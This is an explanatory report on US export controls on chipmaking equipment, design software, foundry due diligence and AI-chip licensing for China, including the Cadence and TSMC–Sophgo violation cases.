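A Chinese chip designer that loses access to TSMC can take its orders to SMIC. If Chinese foundries could make advanced chips in volume, controls on Nvidia's products would achieve little. Since October 2022, BIS has therefore also restricted the machines those foundries use, the parts inside the machines and the engineers who service them.

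### What the machines do

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips on a silicon disc called a wafer, one thin layer at a time. Deposition machines lay down a film of metal or insulator. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine cuts that pattern into the film underneath. Metrology and inspection machines measure the result and look for defects. An advanced wafer goes through dozens of these cycles, with more than a thousand steps in all.

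Five companies sell most chipmaking equipment. ASML dominates lithography, well ahead of Japan's Nikon and Canon. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron lead in deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, leads in metrology and inspection. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC sell good etching and deposition machines, but China is much weaker in lithography.

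The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. Chinese fabs use ASML's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, which can print lines about 38 nanometres wide in one exposure. To print finer patterns, a fab splits each one across several exposures, depositing and etching extra films in between. SMIC used this technique, called multipatterning, to make 7-nanometre processors. It is slow, and small misalignments between exposures ruin chips. It also depends heavily on etching, deposition and measurement equipment, so restricting only lithography machines would leave out much of the equipment SMIC needs.

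### Lists of tools

BIS lists the most advanced chipmaking tools by their technical features and requires a licence to send them to anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. It also requires a licence to send almost anything else, listed or not, to a fab making advanced-node chips.

Listing which machines to restrict is difficult because fabs use similar machines for old and new chips. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published comments on the first list, issued in October 2022. One entry covered a way of depositing tungsten that fabs had used for more than two decades, including on 90-nanometre chips, so BIS narrowed it. BIS dropped another entry, which covered cobalt machines in wide use for 65-nanometre chips. It also added machines that plate cobalt chemically, because the first list covered only those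 that use an electric current.

The 2023 rule also added DUV lithography machines. BIS sorts them mainly by "overlay", or how accurately a machine lines up one pattern with another, because multipatterning depends on this accuracy. Machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better are in the strictest group. Those between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres include older ASML models that many fabs use for ordinary chips.

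### Which fabs count as advanced

The end-use control can apply to a bottle of cleaning fluid if the exporter knows it is going to an advanced fab. BIS classifies a fab as advanced based on the chips the fab makes.

| Type of chip | Limit | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14-nanometre node or smaller, or non-planar transistors | October 2022 |
| NAND (storage memory) | 128 layers or more | October 2022 |
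| DRAM (working memory) | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less | October 2022 |
| DRAM, second version | Cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres, or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre | December 2024 |
| DRAM, third version | Cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die | January 2025 |

NAND makers add capacity by stacking layers, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets its NAND limit by the number of layers. For DRAM, BIS first used the half-pitch, half the distance between neighbouring lines in the pattern. It dropped that measure because a manufacturer could fit in more memory without reaching the limit, by using a more compact cell or stacking dies. The old limit also did not cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

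The second version barely changed the limit for ordinary DRAM. A standard DRAM cell covers six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch, so the earlier 18-nanometre limit works out to 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres, about the same as the new cell-area limit. The density limit had more effect on stacked memory, because a 16-gigabyte HBM3 stack holds 128 gigabits over about 120 square millimetres, nearly four times the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended the December package within seven weeks. The cell-area limit in this third version corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres, so it reaches older production lines than the 18-nanometre limit did.

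An exporter can't always tell what a Chinese fab makes. Several companies asked BIS to publish a list of advanced fabs, arguing that exporters were duplicating each other's research and reaching different conclusions about the same customer. BIS said it would name fabs on the Entity List when it could, but that exporters would still have to check the others themselves.

Each building counts as a separate fab, so a company could put its advanced line next door to an older one and order equipment for the older one. To prevent this, BIS said in December 2024 that if wafers can pass between two connected buildings and one makes advanced chips, the exporter must treat both as advanced unless it can show otherwise. An order for advanced equipment from a fab that supposedly makes only older chips is also a red flag.

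### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

A Chinese toolmaker that can buy American valves, pumps and power supplies could eventually build replacements for the machines that BIS restricts. The October 2022 rule therefore required a licence for any item subject to the EAR that would help develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, including raw materials. Suppliers objected that the rule restricted makers of basic materials as much as makers of advanced components. BIS agreed that the rule was too broad, and in 2023 limited it to items with their own entry on the control list.

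The control still covers parts for machines that make older chips. One commenter argued that China could make such machines without weakening the limits on advanced production. BIS disagreed, saying that Chinese-made equipment would erode its other controls. In December 2024 it clarified that the licence requirement also applies to parts that pass through intermediate steps. For example, an American sensor that goes into a foreign-made pump for Naura can need a licence when it leaves the United States.

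Western toolmakers buy parts from China, and the rule could have stopped them from sending drawings and materials to their suppliers there. BIS gave companies based in the United States and many allied countries a temporary general licence to send them. The December 2024 rule set the licence to expire on December 31, 2026.

This control has a large gap. Suppliers can still ship simple parts that are not on the control list to any toolmaker BIS has not named, and the EAR does not cover Japanese or German parts made without enough American content or technology.

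### The Netherlands and Japan

When BIS acted alone in October 2022, American toolmakers lost orders that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still fill. Many companies told BIS that it should have secured allied support first and warned that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts. BIS replied that the threat was too urgent to wait for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but never published it. From July 23, Japan controlled exports of 23 more types of equipment, covering cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. The Dutch rule took effect on September 1 and was much shorter because it mainly affected ASML and the deposition specialist ASM International. Neither government named China as the target.

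The Dutch list initially covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer DUV machines, but not the older 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023, BIS used the zero de minimis rule to claim authority over those two models when they were going to advanced fabs. In September 2024, the Netherlands added them to its own list, which returned the licensing decisions to the Dutch government. The government added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Japan has also lengthened its list since 2023.

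The US, Dutch and Japanese controls now cover many of the same machines but treat customers differently. The Dutch and Japanese controls work mainly through lists, and officials decide on applications case by case. The United States presumes it will deny applications to supply advanced Chinese fabs, and it also restricts unlisted items going to them. According to a comment BIS published in 2023, no ally had told its own citizens to stop supporting chip production in China. ASML also kept servicing DUV machines in China after it could no longer freely sell new ones of the same model.

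### Sales and stockpiling

Chinese fabs had several months' notice of the Dutch and Japanese rules and used that time to buy equipment. The table shows equipment sales in China, as reported by the industry's trade association, SEMI, and ASML's sales there.

| Year | All chipmaking equipment sold in China | ASML's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | €2.7 billion |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | €2.9 billion |
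| 2023 | $36.6 billion | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | €10.2 billion |

SEMI's figures include foreign-owned fabs in China. Not all of the increase was stockpiling. ASML said it was delivering machines from old orders that it had been too busy to fill, mostly for making older types of chip, and China was building many fabs for such chips at the time. But ASML's sales to China more than doubled in the year the Dutch government announced restrictions, and fabs that expected to lose access had good reason to buy early. China still accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025. In January 2026 ASML forecast that China's share of its total sales would fall to about 20% that year.

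A machine bought in 2023 can work for twenty years if someone maintains it. The sales boom gave Chinese fabs a large supply of equipment to maintain, which made the rules on parts and servicing more important.

### The December 2024 package

The package contained two rules. One added 140 companies to the Entity List and removed three from BIS's validated end user programme, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The other introduced the limit on HBM and extended American authority over foreign-made equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counted eight new control-list entries and eight revised ones. China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite, Holland & Knight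 (2024) reported.

BIS used the package to draw finer distinctions between types of equipment. ECCN 3B001 now covers tools intended only or specifically for advanced production, which need a licence for every customer in China. Two new entries, 3B993 and 3B994, cover tools that help make advanced chips but also have ordinary uses, and whether they need a licence depends on the customer. BIS moved seven types of equipment from 3B001 to 3B993, including less accurate DUV lithography machines, so the package partly relaxed the controls on unlisted fabs making older chips.

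The new tool types show which workarounds worried BIS:

- Etching machines that drill the deep, narrow holes used to connect stacked memory dies. The control starts at holes ten times as deep as they are wide, cut at more than 7 micrometres a minute.
- Nanoimprint machines, which stamp a pattern onto the wafer and so avoid the need for an extreme-ultraviolet machine.
- Equipment that raises the output of controlled DUV machines already in a fab.
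- Inspection machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or less, and instruments that help DUV machines align repeated exposures.

Some of the same improvements come from software. Computational lithography software alters a pattern in advance to cancel printing distortions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it can help DUV machines print features below 40 nanometres. The package controlled that software, along with certain programs for multipatterning and for packaging several chips together. It also confirmed that a software key needs the same authorisation as the program it unlocks. A company added to the Entity List can therefore lose access to a program it already uses when its subscription comes up for renewal.

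A toolmaker based in Japan, the Netherlands or another of the 33 exempted countries can lose part of the exemption by shipping from elsewhere. For example, a Japanese company needs a licence to supply a footnote 5 customer with 3B993 tools from a factory in Malaysia. South Korea is not among the 33, but its exporters need a licence to supply such customers only if the tool is in 3B993 and Seoul has no equivalent control on it. Taiwanese toolmakers need licences for a much longer list of tools.

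BIS also created a licence exception for fabs that make older chips but are restricted by name, though only one qualified at first. Suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report each installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced chips.

The package remains the basis of the equipment controls. Morrison Foerster listed no changes to them in the November 2026 rule.

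### Servicing and spare parts

Chipmaking machines wear out quickly for such expensive equipment. The plasma in an etching machine erodes the inside of the chamber as well as the wafer. Lithography machines need new laser parts, clean optics and frequent recalibration, because an error of a few nanometres can spoil every chip on a wafer. A machine that goes without service usually keeps running for a while, but it breaks down more often and produces more defective chips, until the fab has to use it for less demanding layers or strip it for parts. Toolmakers often keep their own engineers in customers' fabs for this reason.

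Suppose an American etching machine in Shanghai needs a new seal that is not on the control list. If the fab makes 7-nanometre chips, the seal needs a licence. If the fab makes 28-nanometre chips with planar transistors and is not on the Entity List, the supplier can normally ship the seal without one. BIS confirmed in 2023 that replacing a part in a finished machine does not count as producing chipmaking equipment, so the control on supplying Chinese toolmakers does not apply either. If the fab is on the Entity List, whether the seal needs a licence depends on the terms of the fab's listing.

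The licence exception for fabs that make older chips doesn't let suppliers repair, or even help operate, the more advanced machines that a fab already owns.

Service requests can also reveal evasion. In December 2024 BIS told suppliers to be suspicious if someone had modified a machine for more advanced work after export, or if the supplier did not know how the customer had obtained a licence for it. It also warned them about new customers that have the same senior engineers as a company now on the Entity List, or that ask for service the supplier once designed for such a company. A supplier that ignores these signs risks a penalty even if it only sends a technician.

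Cutting off service leaves the US government with less information, because fewer outsiders know where the machines are once the toolmakers' engineers leave. When a commenter warned in 2023 that Chinese foundries might resell equipment to military manufacturers, BIS cited the toolmakers' on-site staff as one of the safeguards.

### Americans working in Chinese fabs

The October 2022 rule also restricted people. BIS used ECRA's power over what Americans do abroad to declare that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. From October 12, five days after the rule's release, Americans needed a licence to ship, service or help supply items for an advanced Chinese fab, even if the items were outside the EAR. Without this requirement, an American engineer could have installed a Dutch machine whose export BIS had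 no power to block.

"US persons" include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, refugees and people granted asylum, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone physically in the United States. For the most advanced machines, the restriction applies at any fab in China, whatever the fab makes.

Companies reacted within days. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, directly or indirectly, until it had worked out what the rule meant. Lam and KLA withdrew staff from the memory maker YMTC, and Naura told its American engineers to stop developing equipment. Applied Materials cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $400 million, and Lam expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023.

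The rule put some senior executives at Chinese chip companies in a difficult position because they were American citizens. The *Wall Street Journal* found at least 43 such executives at 16 listed companies. One was Gerald Yin, the founder of AMEC, who had worked at Applied Materials. By 2025 AMEC was reporting him as a Chinese citizen.

BIS narrowed the rule twice. Three weeks after releasing it, BIS issued guidance that the rule was not meant to cover clerical work such as preparing shipping or financial documents. In October 2023, BIS excluded Americans who work for companies that are based in the United States or many allied countries and are not majority-owned by a China-based company. Americans at ASML or Tokyo Electron could then resume work that the Dutch or Japanese government allowed, but the rule still applied to Americans at Chinese toolmakers such as Naura.

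The exclusion made the rule fairer to allied companies but weaker. The rule now mainly limits American expertise inside Chinese firms. It does not cover Chinese engineers who trained in the United States and then left, unless they hold American citizenship or residency.

### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all had advanced production in China when BIS announced the October 2022 controls. Samsung makes around 40% of its NAND in Xi'an. SK Hynix has a large DRAM fab in Wuxi and bought Intel's NAND fab in Dalian in a $9 billion deal agreed in 2020. TSMC makes 16- and 28-nanometre chips in Nanjing. After the controls were announced, KLA prepared to stop supplying SK Hynix in China. BIS gave all three chipmakers one-year authorisations within days of the announcement.

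In October 2023 BIS replaced Samsung's and SK Hynix's authorisations with validated end user (VEU) status, which had no end date and let suppliers ship approved equipment without separate licences. TSMC's Nanjing fab received the same status in 2024. American toolmakers kept their customers, and the two South Korean companies could keep improving their fabs, which gave them an advantage over Chinese-owned competitors.

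On August 29, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would end the arrangement for the South Korean fabs, calling it a "Biden-era loophole". TSMC soon learned that it would lose its status too. The revocations took effect on December 31. BIS had estimated that the South Korean fabs alone would need 1,000 more licence applications a year, more than its staff could handle. Instead, it gave all three companies annual licences for 2026. These let suppliers ship specified equipment and technology up to set quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

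The department had said it would license what the fabs needed to keep operating, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. This distinction is hard to apply to NAND, because manufacturers cut the cost of storage by adding layers, and a fab that stays at today's number becomes less competitive every year. The annual licences have evidently not kept the fabs from upgrading. In August 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND fabs through 2027 and upgrading existing lines. Samsung said it was modernising in close cooperation with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026).

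Both companies are also testing Chinese machines in case the United States tightens its limits on exports and maintenance. These machines cost 20% to 30% less than Western ones, according to a Thai-language report by bangkokbiznews (2026). An order from Samsung would give a Chinese toolmaker money and experience meeting the requirements of one of the world's most demanding customers, which the controls on parts are supposed to delay.

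SK Hynix has tested the policy most directly. Its American subsidiary Solidigm plans to spend about $45 billion on two NAND fabs in Marcy, New York, and says it needs to earn part of the money by expanding in Dalian. AsiaOne reported that Solidigm's executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August 2026. In late October Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said the United States still did not want to send more tools to expand or upgrade fabs in China. As of November 4 the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the equipment for Dalian, and was negotiating a separate licence to keep the existing fab there running in 2027. The Treasury would also have to waive its restrictions on American investment in China, and was waiting for Commerce to decide.

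## Screening chip designers through design software and foundries

A Chinese company can get its own AI chip without a Chinese fab by designing the chip and ordering it from TSMC or Samsung, as Huawei did with TSMC until 2020. To do this, it needs design software, which comes mostly from American suppliers, and a foundry willing to take the order. BIS has restricted both, but relies much more on the foundries.

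### What design software does

A large processor has tens of billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers describe what the chip should do in a kind of programming language. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a network of logic gates, decides where each gate goes and routes the wires between them. It also simulates the chip to find errors before anyone pays to make it. The foundry makes the chip from the resulting layout file.

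Synopsys and Cadence, both based in California, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business based in Oregon, sell about three-quarters of the world's EDA software. Their work with foundries helps them keep that share. Every manufacturing process has its own design rules, and the three suppliers spend years working with TSMC, Samsung and Intel so that their software follows those rules. China's leading supplier, Empyrean, has good tools for analogue chips but no complete set for the most advanced processors. BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024.

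### From a narrow control to a near-total one

BIS restricted some chip design software in August 2022, two months before its first AI chip controls. The rule covered programs specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors. The gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side in these transistors, but on only three sides in the older FinFET design. The newer transistors leak less current, which matters at about 3 nanometres and below. Samsung had started making them a few weeks before the rule, and no Chinese foundry could make them at the time.

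The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on this control in December 2021, so it did not put American suppliers at a disadvantage. It also did little to stop Chinese AI chips, because designers could still buy software for 5- and 7-nanometre processors, which used FinFETs. Much of the same software works for both kinds of transistor, and BIS was unsure which features mattered only for the new one, so it asked companies for advice and delayed this part of the rule by 60 days.

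In late May 2025 BIS sent "is informed" letters to the three big suppliers, requiring a licence for almost all EDA software and related technology going to China, or to Chinese military users elsewhere. Most Chinese customers had previously needed no licence for ordinary design software, so the letters affected even companies designing chips for washing machines. Synopsys, which made about 16% of its sales in China, withdrew its financial forecast and told its staff there to stop selling. BIS withdrew the letters on July 2 as part of a trade deal with Beijing.

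The six-week cutoff was too short to show the effects of a lasting one. Customers can keep using their existing programs until their licences expire, and pirated copies circulate in China, but neither comes with the updates that a new manufacturing process requires. A long cutoff would also send Chinese designers' money to Empyrean. The bigger problem for BIS is that the same program can lay out a phone processor or an AI chip, and its supplier usually doesn't see the design. BIS can therefore use software controls to cut off a named company or a whole country, but not easily to stop only AI chips.

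### Cadence and the customer with two names

Blocking sales to a named company depends on the supplier's staff being honest about who the customer is. In July 2025 Cadence, a chip design software company, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put this military university on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers it believed supported nuclear weapons work.

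Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university for years, calling it Central South CAD Center. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales in China told colleagues to use that name in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees in China hid the customer's identity from the company's export compliance staff. The sales of software, hardware and ready-made circuit designs came to about $45 million. Cadence also transferred some of the contracts, without a licence, to Phytium, a chip designer closely tied to the university.

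Cadence agreed to pay just over $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, about three times the value of the sales, and to serve three years' probation. The penalty gives head offices a reason to check what their Chinese sales teams tell them. But it came ten years after the first emails, and the university had the software for most of that time.

### How TSMC made dies for Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, but it had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

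Two rules should have stopped the order. The foreign direct product rule for Huawei covers chips that a supplier knows are for Huawei, and 3A090.a sets a total processing performance (TPP) limit of 4,800. Outside estimates put the 910B's TPP at just over 5,000. But to apply these rules, TSMC needed to know who would get the dies and how fast the finished chips would be.

Estimates of how many dies Huawei received range from two million to three million. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that government sources had told him it was more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated that almost three million dies matched Sophgo's design. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million and reported that Sophgo had bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers. Its estimate is plausible, because $500 million buys 50,000 wafers at about $10,000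 each, and 2.9 million dies would mean 58 good ones per wafer, out of roughly 80 that fit.

Even the low estimate of two million dies would be enough for a million of Huawei's next chip, the 910C, before packaging losses, since each chip uses two dies. By comparison, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In October 2025, TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910C as well.

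Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That would fit SemiAnalysis's estimate, since the law allows a civil penalty of twice the transaction's value.

### The presumption of January 2025

BIS had already warned foundries about customers who misdescribe their chips. Since October 2023, it had treated an order as suspicious if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This warning sign had two weaknesses. Some controlled chips have fewer transistors, such as Nvidia's L4, which has about 36 billion and falls under 3A090.a. Foundries also often ship bare dies, and another company adds the memory later, during packaging.

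After the Sophgo discovery, BIS sent TSMC a letter telling it to stop shipping Chinese customers certain AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then set a rule for every foundry, which companies had to follow from January 31, 2025. The rule reverses the burden of proof when a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. ArentFox Schiff pointed out that without the data-centre presumption, some chips would escape the licence requirement because they are meant for other uses.

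The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS trusts the designer. BIS initially named 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek, and a foundry may rely on their statements of a chip's TPP and performance density. Others can apply to the End-User Review Committee, which also decides on Entity List additions. Companies based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is based there, cannot apply, because BIS reasoned that their governments might press them to mislead foundries.

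A designer that BIS has not yet approved can be "authorised" if its headquarters are in Taiwan or one of the allied countries that BIS lists, and it has no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer has to answer a questionnaire from the foundry, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. The foundry reports to BIS every quarter on what it made for the designer.

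If BIS does not trust the designer, the foundry can still overcome the presumption by counting transistors. Either the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies does. Whoever packages the chip must then confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The count for each die is an estimate:

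Approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × die area in square millimetres

The packager counts all the dies in a package together, so a designer can't stay under the limit by splitting a large chip into several small dies and joining them in one package. BIS chose this test because a foundry knows which process it used and can measure a die, while a chip's speed is hard to work out even from the full design file. The foundry's contract may also forbid it to analyse that file.

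### One phone chip under both versions of the rule

In May 2025, the Beijing phone maker Xiaomi introduced the XRING O1, a processor that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process. Its die measures 109 square millimetres. The part of the chip that runs AI models does 44 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, its TPP is about 350, far below 1,600, the lowest TPP that 3A090.a or .b covers.

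TSMC has to presume that the chip is a data-centre AI chip because it is made below 16 nanometres. Xiaomi is based in China and so can be neither approved nor authorised, which means only the transistor count can overcome that presumption. The process can fit roughly 216 million transistors in a square millimetre, or 23.5 billion on the die. Xiaomi's own figure is 19 billion, because no real design reaches the maximum density. Both figures are below 30 billion, so TSMC could ship the chip without a licence if it or an approved company did the packaging.

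The same test would have caught Sophgo's order. Outside estimates put the 910B's die at about 665 square millimetres. At around 91 million transistors per square millimetre, its count under the test would be about 60 billion transistors.

On November 19, 2026, BIS stopped accepting a transistor count from either the foundry or an approved packager if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), these countries include Singapore and the four others that BIS added to the licence requirement in the same rule. The table shows how the change affects designers based in the same country as their parents.

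| How the foundry can overcome the presumption | Chinese designer, before | Chinese designer, now | Singaporean designer, now | German designer, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS has approved the designer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The designer is authorised | No | No | No | Yes |
| The foundry packages the chip and counts transistors | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An approved packager counts transistors | Yes | No | No | Yes |

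TSMC now needs a licence to send Xiaomi its phone chip. A Singaporean start-up with the same design could apply for approval, but restricted shipments would need a licence until it was approved.

The German company's authorised status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31. After that, a designer is authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and add 20 approved designers. Authorised status matters less to a German designer now that the worldwide licence requirement is gone, but it still matters when the foundry ships to a customer in China.

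### Objections and the case for the burden

Foundries reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC halted some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers obtained American licences, leaving most Chinese designers with its 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Samsung also paused some shipments. According to 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, the *Financial Times* named Baidu's chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung customers. Nobody has confirmed how many chips the pauses cover.

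The main complaint is that the rule now catches products that have nothing to do with AI data centres. Morales (2026) pointed out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old and that the rule threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. An industry source told the *Financial Times* that Washington would probably license phone chips, but that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production. South Korean companies are also worried because six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, and small designers without approved status had been using these packagers to ship without a licence.

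BIS justified the change as a way for the government to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. It fears that a Chinese-funded front company in Southeast Asia could evade the controls by keeping each chip under the transistor limit and ordering large numbers from Taiwan or South Korea.

In 2020 the American company Groq released a 14-nanometre AI chip with 26.8 billion transistors and no HBM. It does 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 6,000, well above the limit in 3A090.a. A designer who lied about the speed of such a chip would still have passed the transistor test. Every single-die chip made at 16 nanometres would have passed, because even the largest die a machine can print counts as only about 25 billion transistors.

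A lower limit would not solve the problem, because Groq's chip and Xiaomi's phone processor get roughly the same number under BIS's formula. A limit on die area would not solve it either, because a die the size of Xiaomi's with the performance density of an H100 would have a TPP of about 2,100 and fall under 3A090.a. Someone has to look at what the chip does, and the foundry is badly placed to do that when the customer has a reason to lie.

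That is a good argument for some kind of review, but a full licence application for every phone and television chip is a burdensome way to do it. BIS could reduce the burden by licensing a design once and letting the foundry make it for several years, if the foundry reports any changes. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to propose alternatives, according to Morrison Foerster, but the rule applies in the meantime.

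## Licensing chips for China and charging for the licence

A Chinese company that can't get its own AI chip made abroad can still try to buy one from Nvidia or AMD. The best American chips have needed a licence for China since 2022, and for most of that time applicants could expect a refusal. But the government has reversed its position on particular chips several times, often without changing the regulations, and in August 2025 it began asking for money in return for licences.

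### From the A800 to the H20

In late August 2022, six weeks before the first chip rule, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 in China. AMD received a similar letter about its MI250. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk.

Nvidia's replacements, the A800 and H800, had chip-to-chip links slow enough that they needed no licence, so BIS did not have to decide which Chinese companies could buy them. China's largest internet companies reportedly ordered $5 billion worth, most of it for delivery in 2024. Before Nvidia could deliver most of those orders, the October 2023 rule required licences for both chips, with a presumption of denial. Companies were supposed to have about a month before the rule took effect, but within a week the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately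 to its data-centre chips.

AMD also designed a weaker chip for China, the MI309. American officials reportedly told the company in early 2024 that the chip was still too powerful to sell there without a licence. AMD later sold a different chip in China, the MI308. Nvidia's H20 stayed below every published limit, and Nvidia sold it in China for more than a year without applying for a licence.

### The H20 licence requirement and its reversal

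On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, citing concern that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It also had $2.5 billion of orders that it couldn't ship. AMD needed a licence for the MI308 too, and wrote off about $800 million. The losses were large because both companies had made these chips for China and had few other customers for them.

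In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and AMD received the same assurance. BIS did not withdraw the requirement or publish a new review policy, so an outsider reading the regulations would not have known of the change. This let officials reverse course in a day, but it left other companies without a published standard to plan around.

Beijing then became the main obstacle. According to Fortune (2025), China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over fears that the H20 could be tracked or switched off remotely. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying it. In late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that some Chinese customers had received licences but that Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them, according to Capital Brief. Nvidia's sales to customers billed in China fell to $2.8 billion that quarter, from $3.7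 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). In the following quarter it sold about $50 million of H20s. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last three months of 2025.

### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's. Trump excluded the newer Blackwell chips and said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel.

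BIS turned the announcement into a rule five weeks later. A chip can get case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth figure covers all memory connected to the processor, whether inside the package or on the circuit board beside it, so a manufacturer can't get under the limit by moving some of the memory. The table uses the companies' advertised figures.

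| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Below both ceilings |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Below both ceilings |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above both ceilings |

BIS did not explain how it chose the ceilings, but AMD's MI325X probably determined the one for TPP, since the chip is less than 1% below it. Half a Blackwell chip would fall below the ceilings, with a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. But Nvidia could not introduce such a chip for China under the policy, which covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

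The policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Shipments directly from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial. A Taiwanese foundry makes the H200, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China.

The official reason for the detour is testing. Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm each shipment's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. It can test a sample, which it chooses itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters using it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

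This would catch a company that shipped a faster chip under an H200 label. It does nothing about what happens to a genuine H200 after delivery, which the rule leaves to promises by the exporter and the customer:

- The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no company on the Entity List is involved or will have remote access.
- The customer describes how it screens its own clients and how it physically protects the chips.
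- The exporter gives BIS a list of intended cloud clients that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose ultimate parent is based there.
- A customer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

Taken literally, the condition on weights would stop Alibaba from training a model on licensed H200s and then letting anyone download it, as the company has with many earlier models. BIS would probably struggle to find out which chips Alibaba had used.

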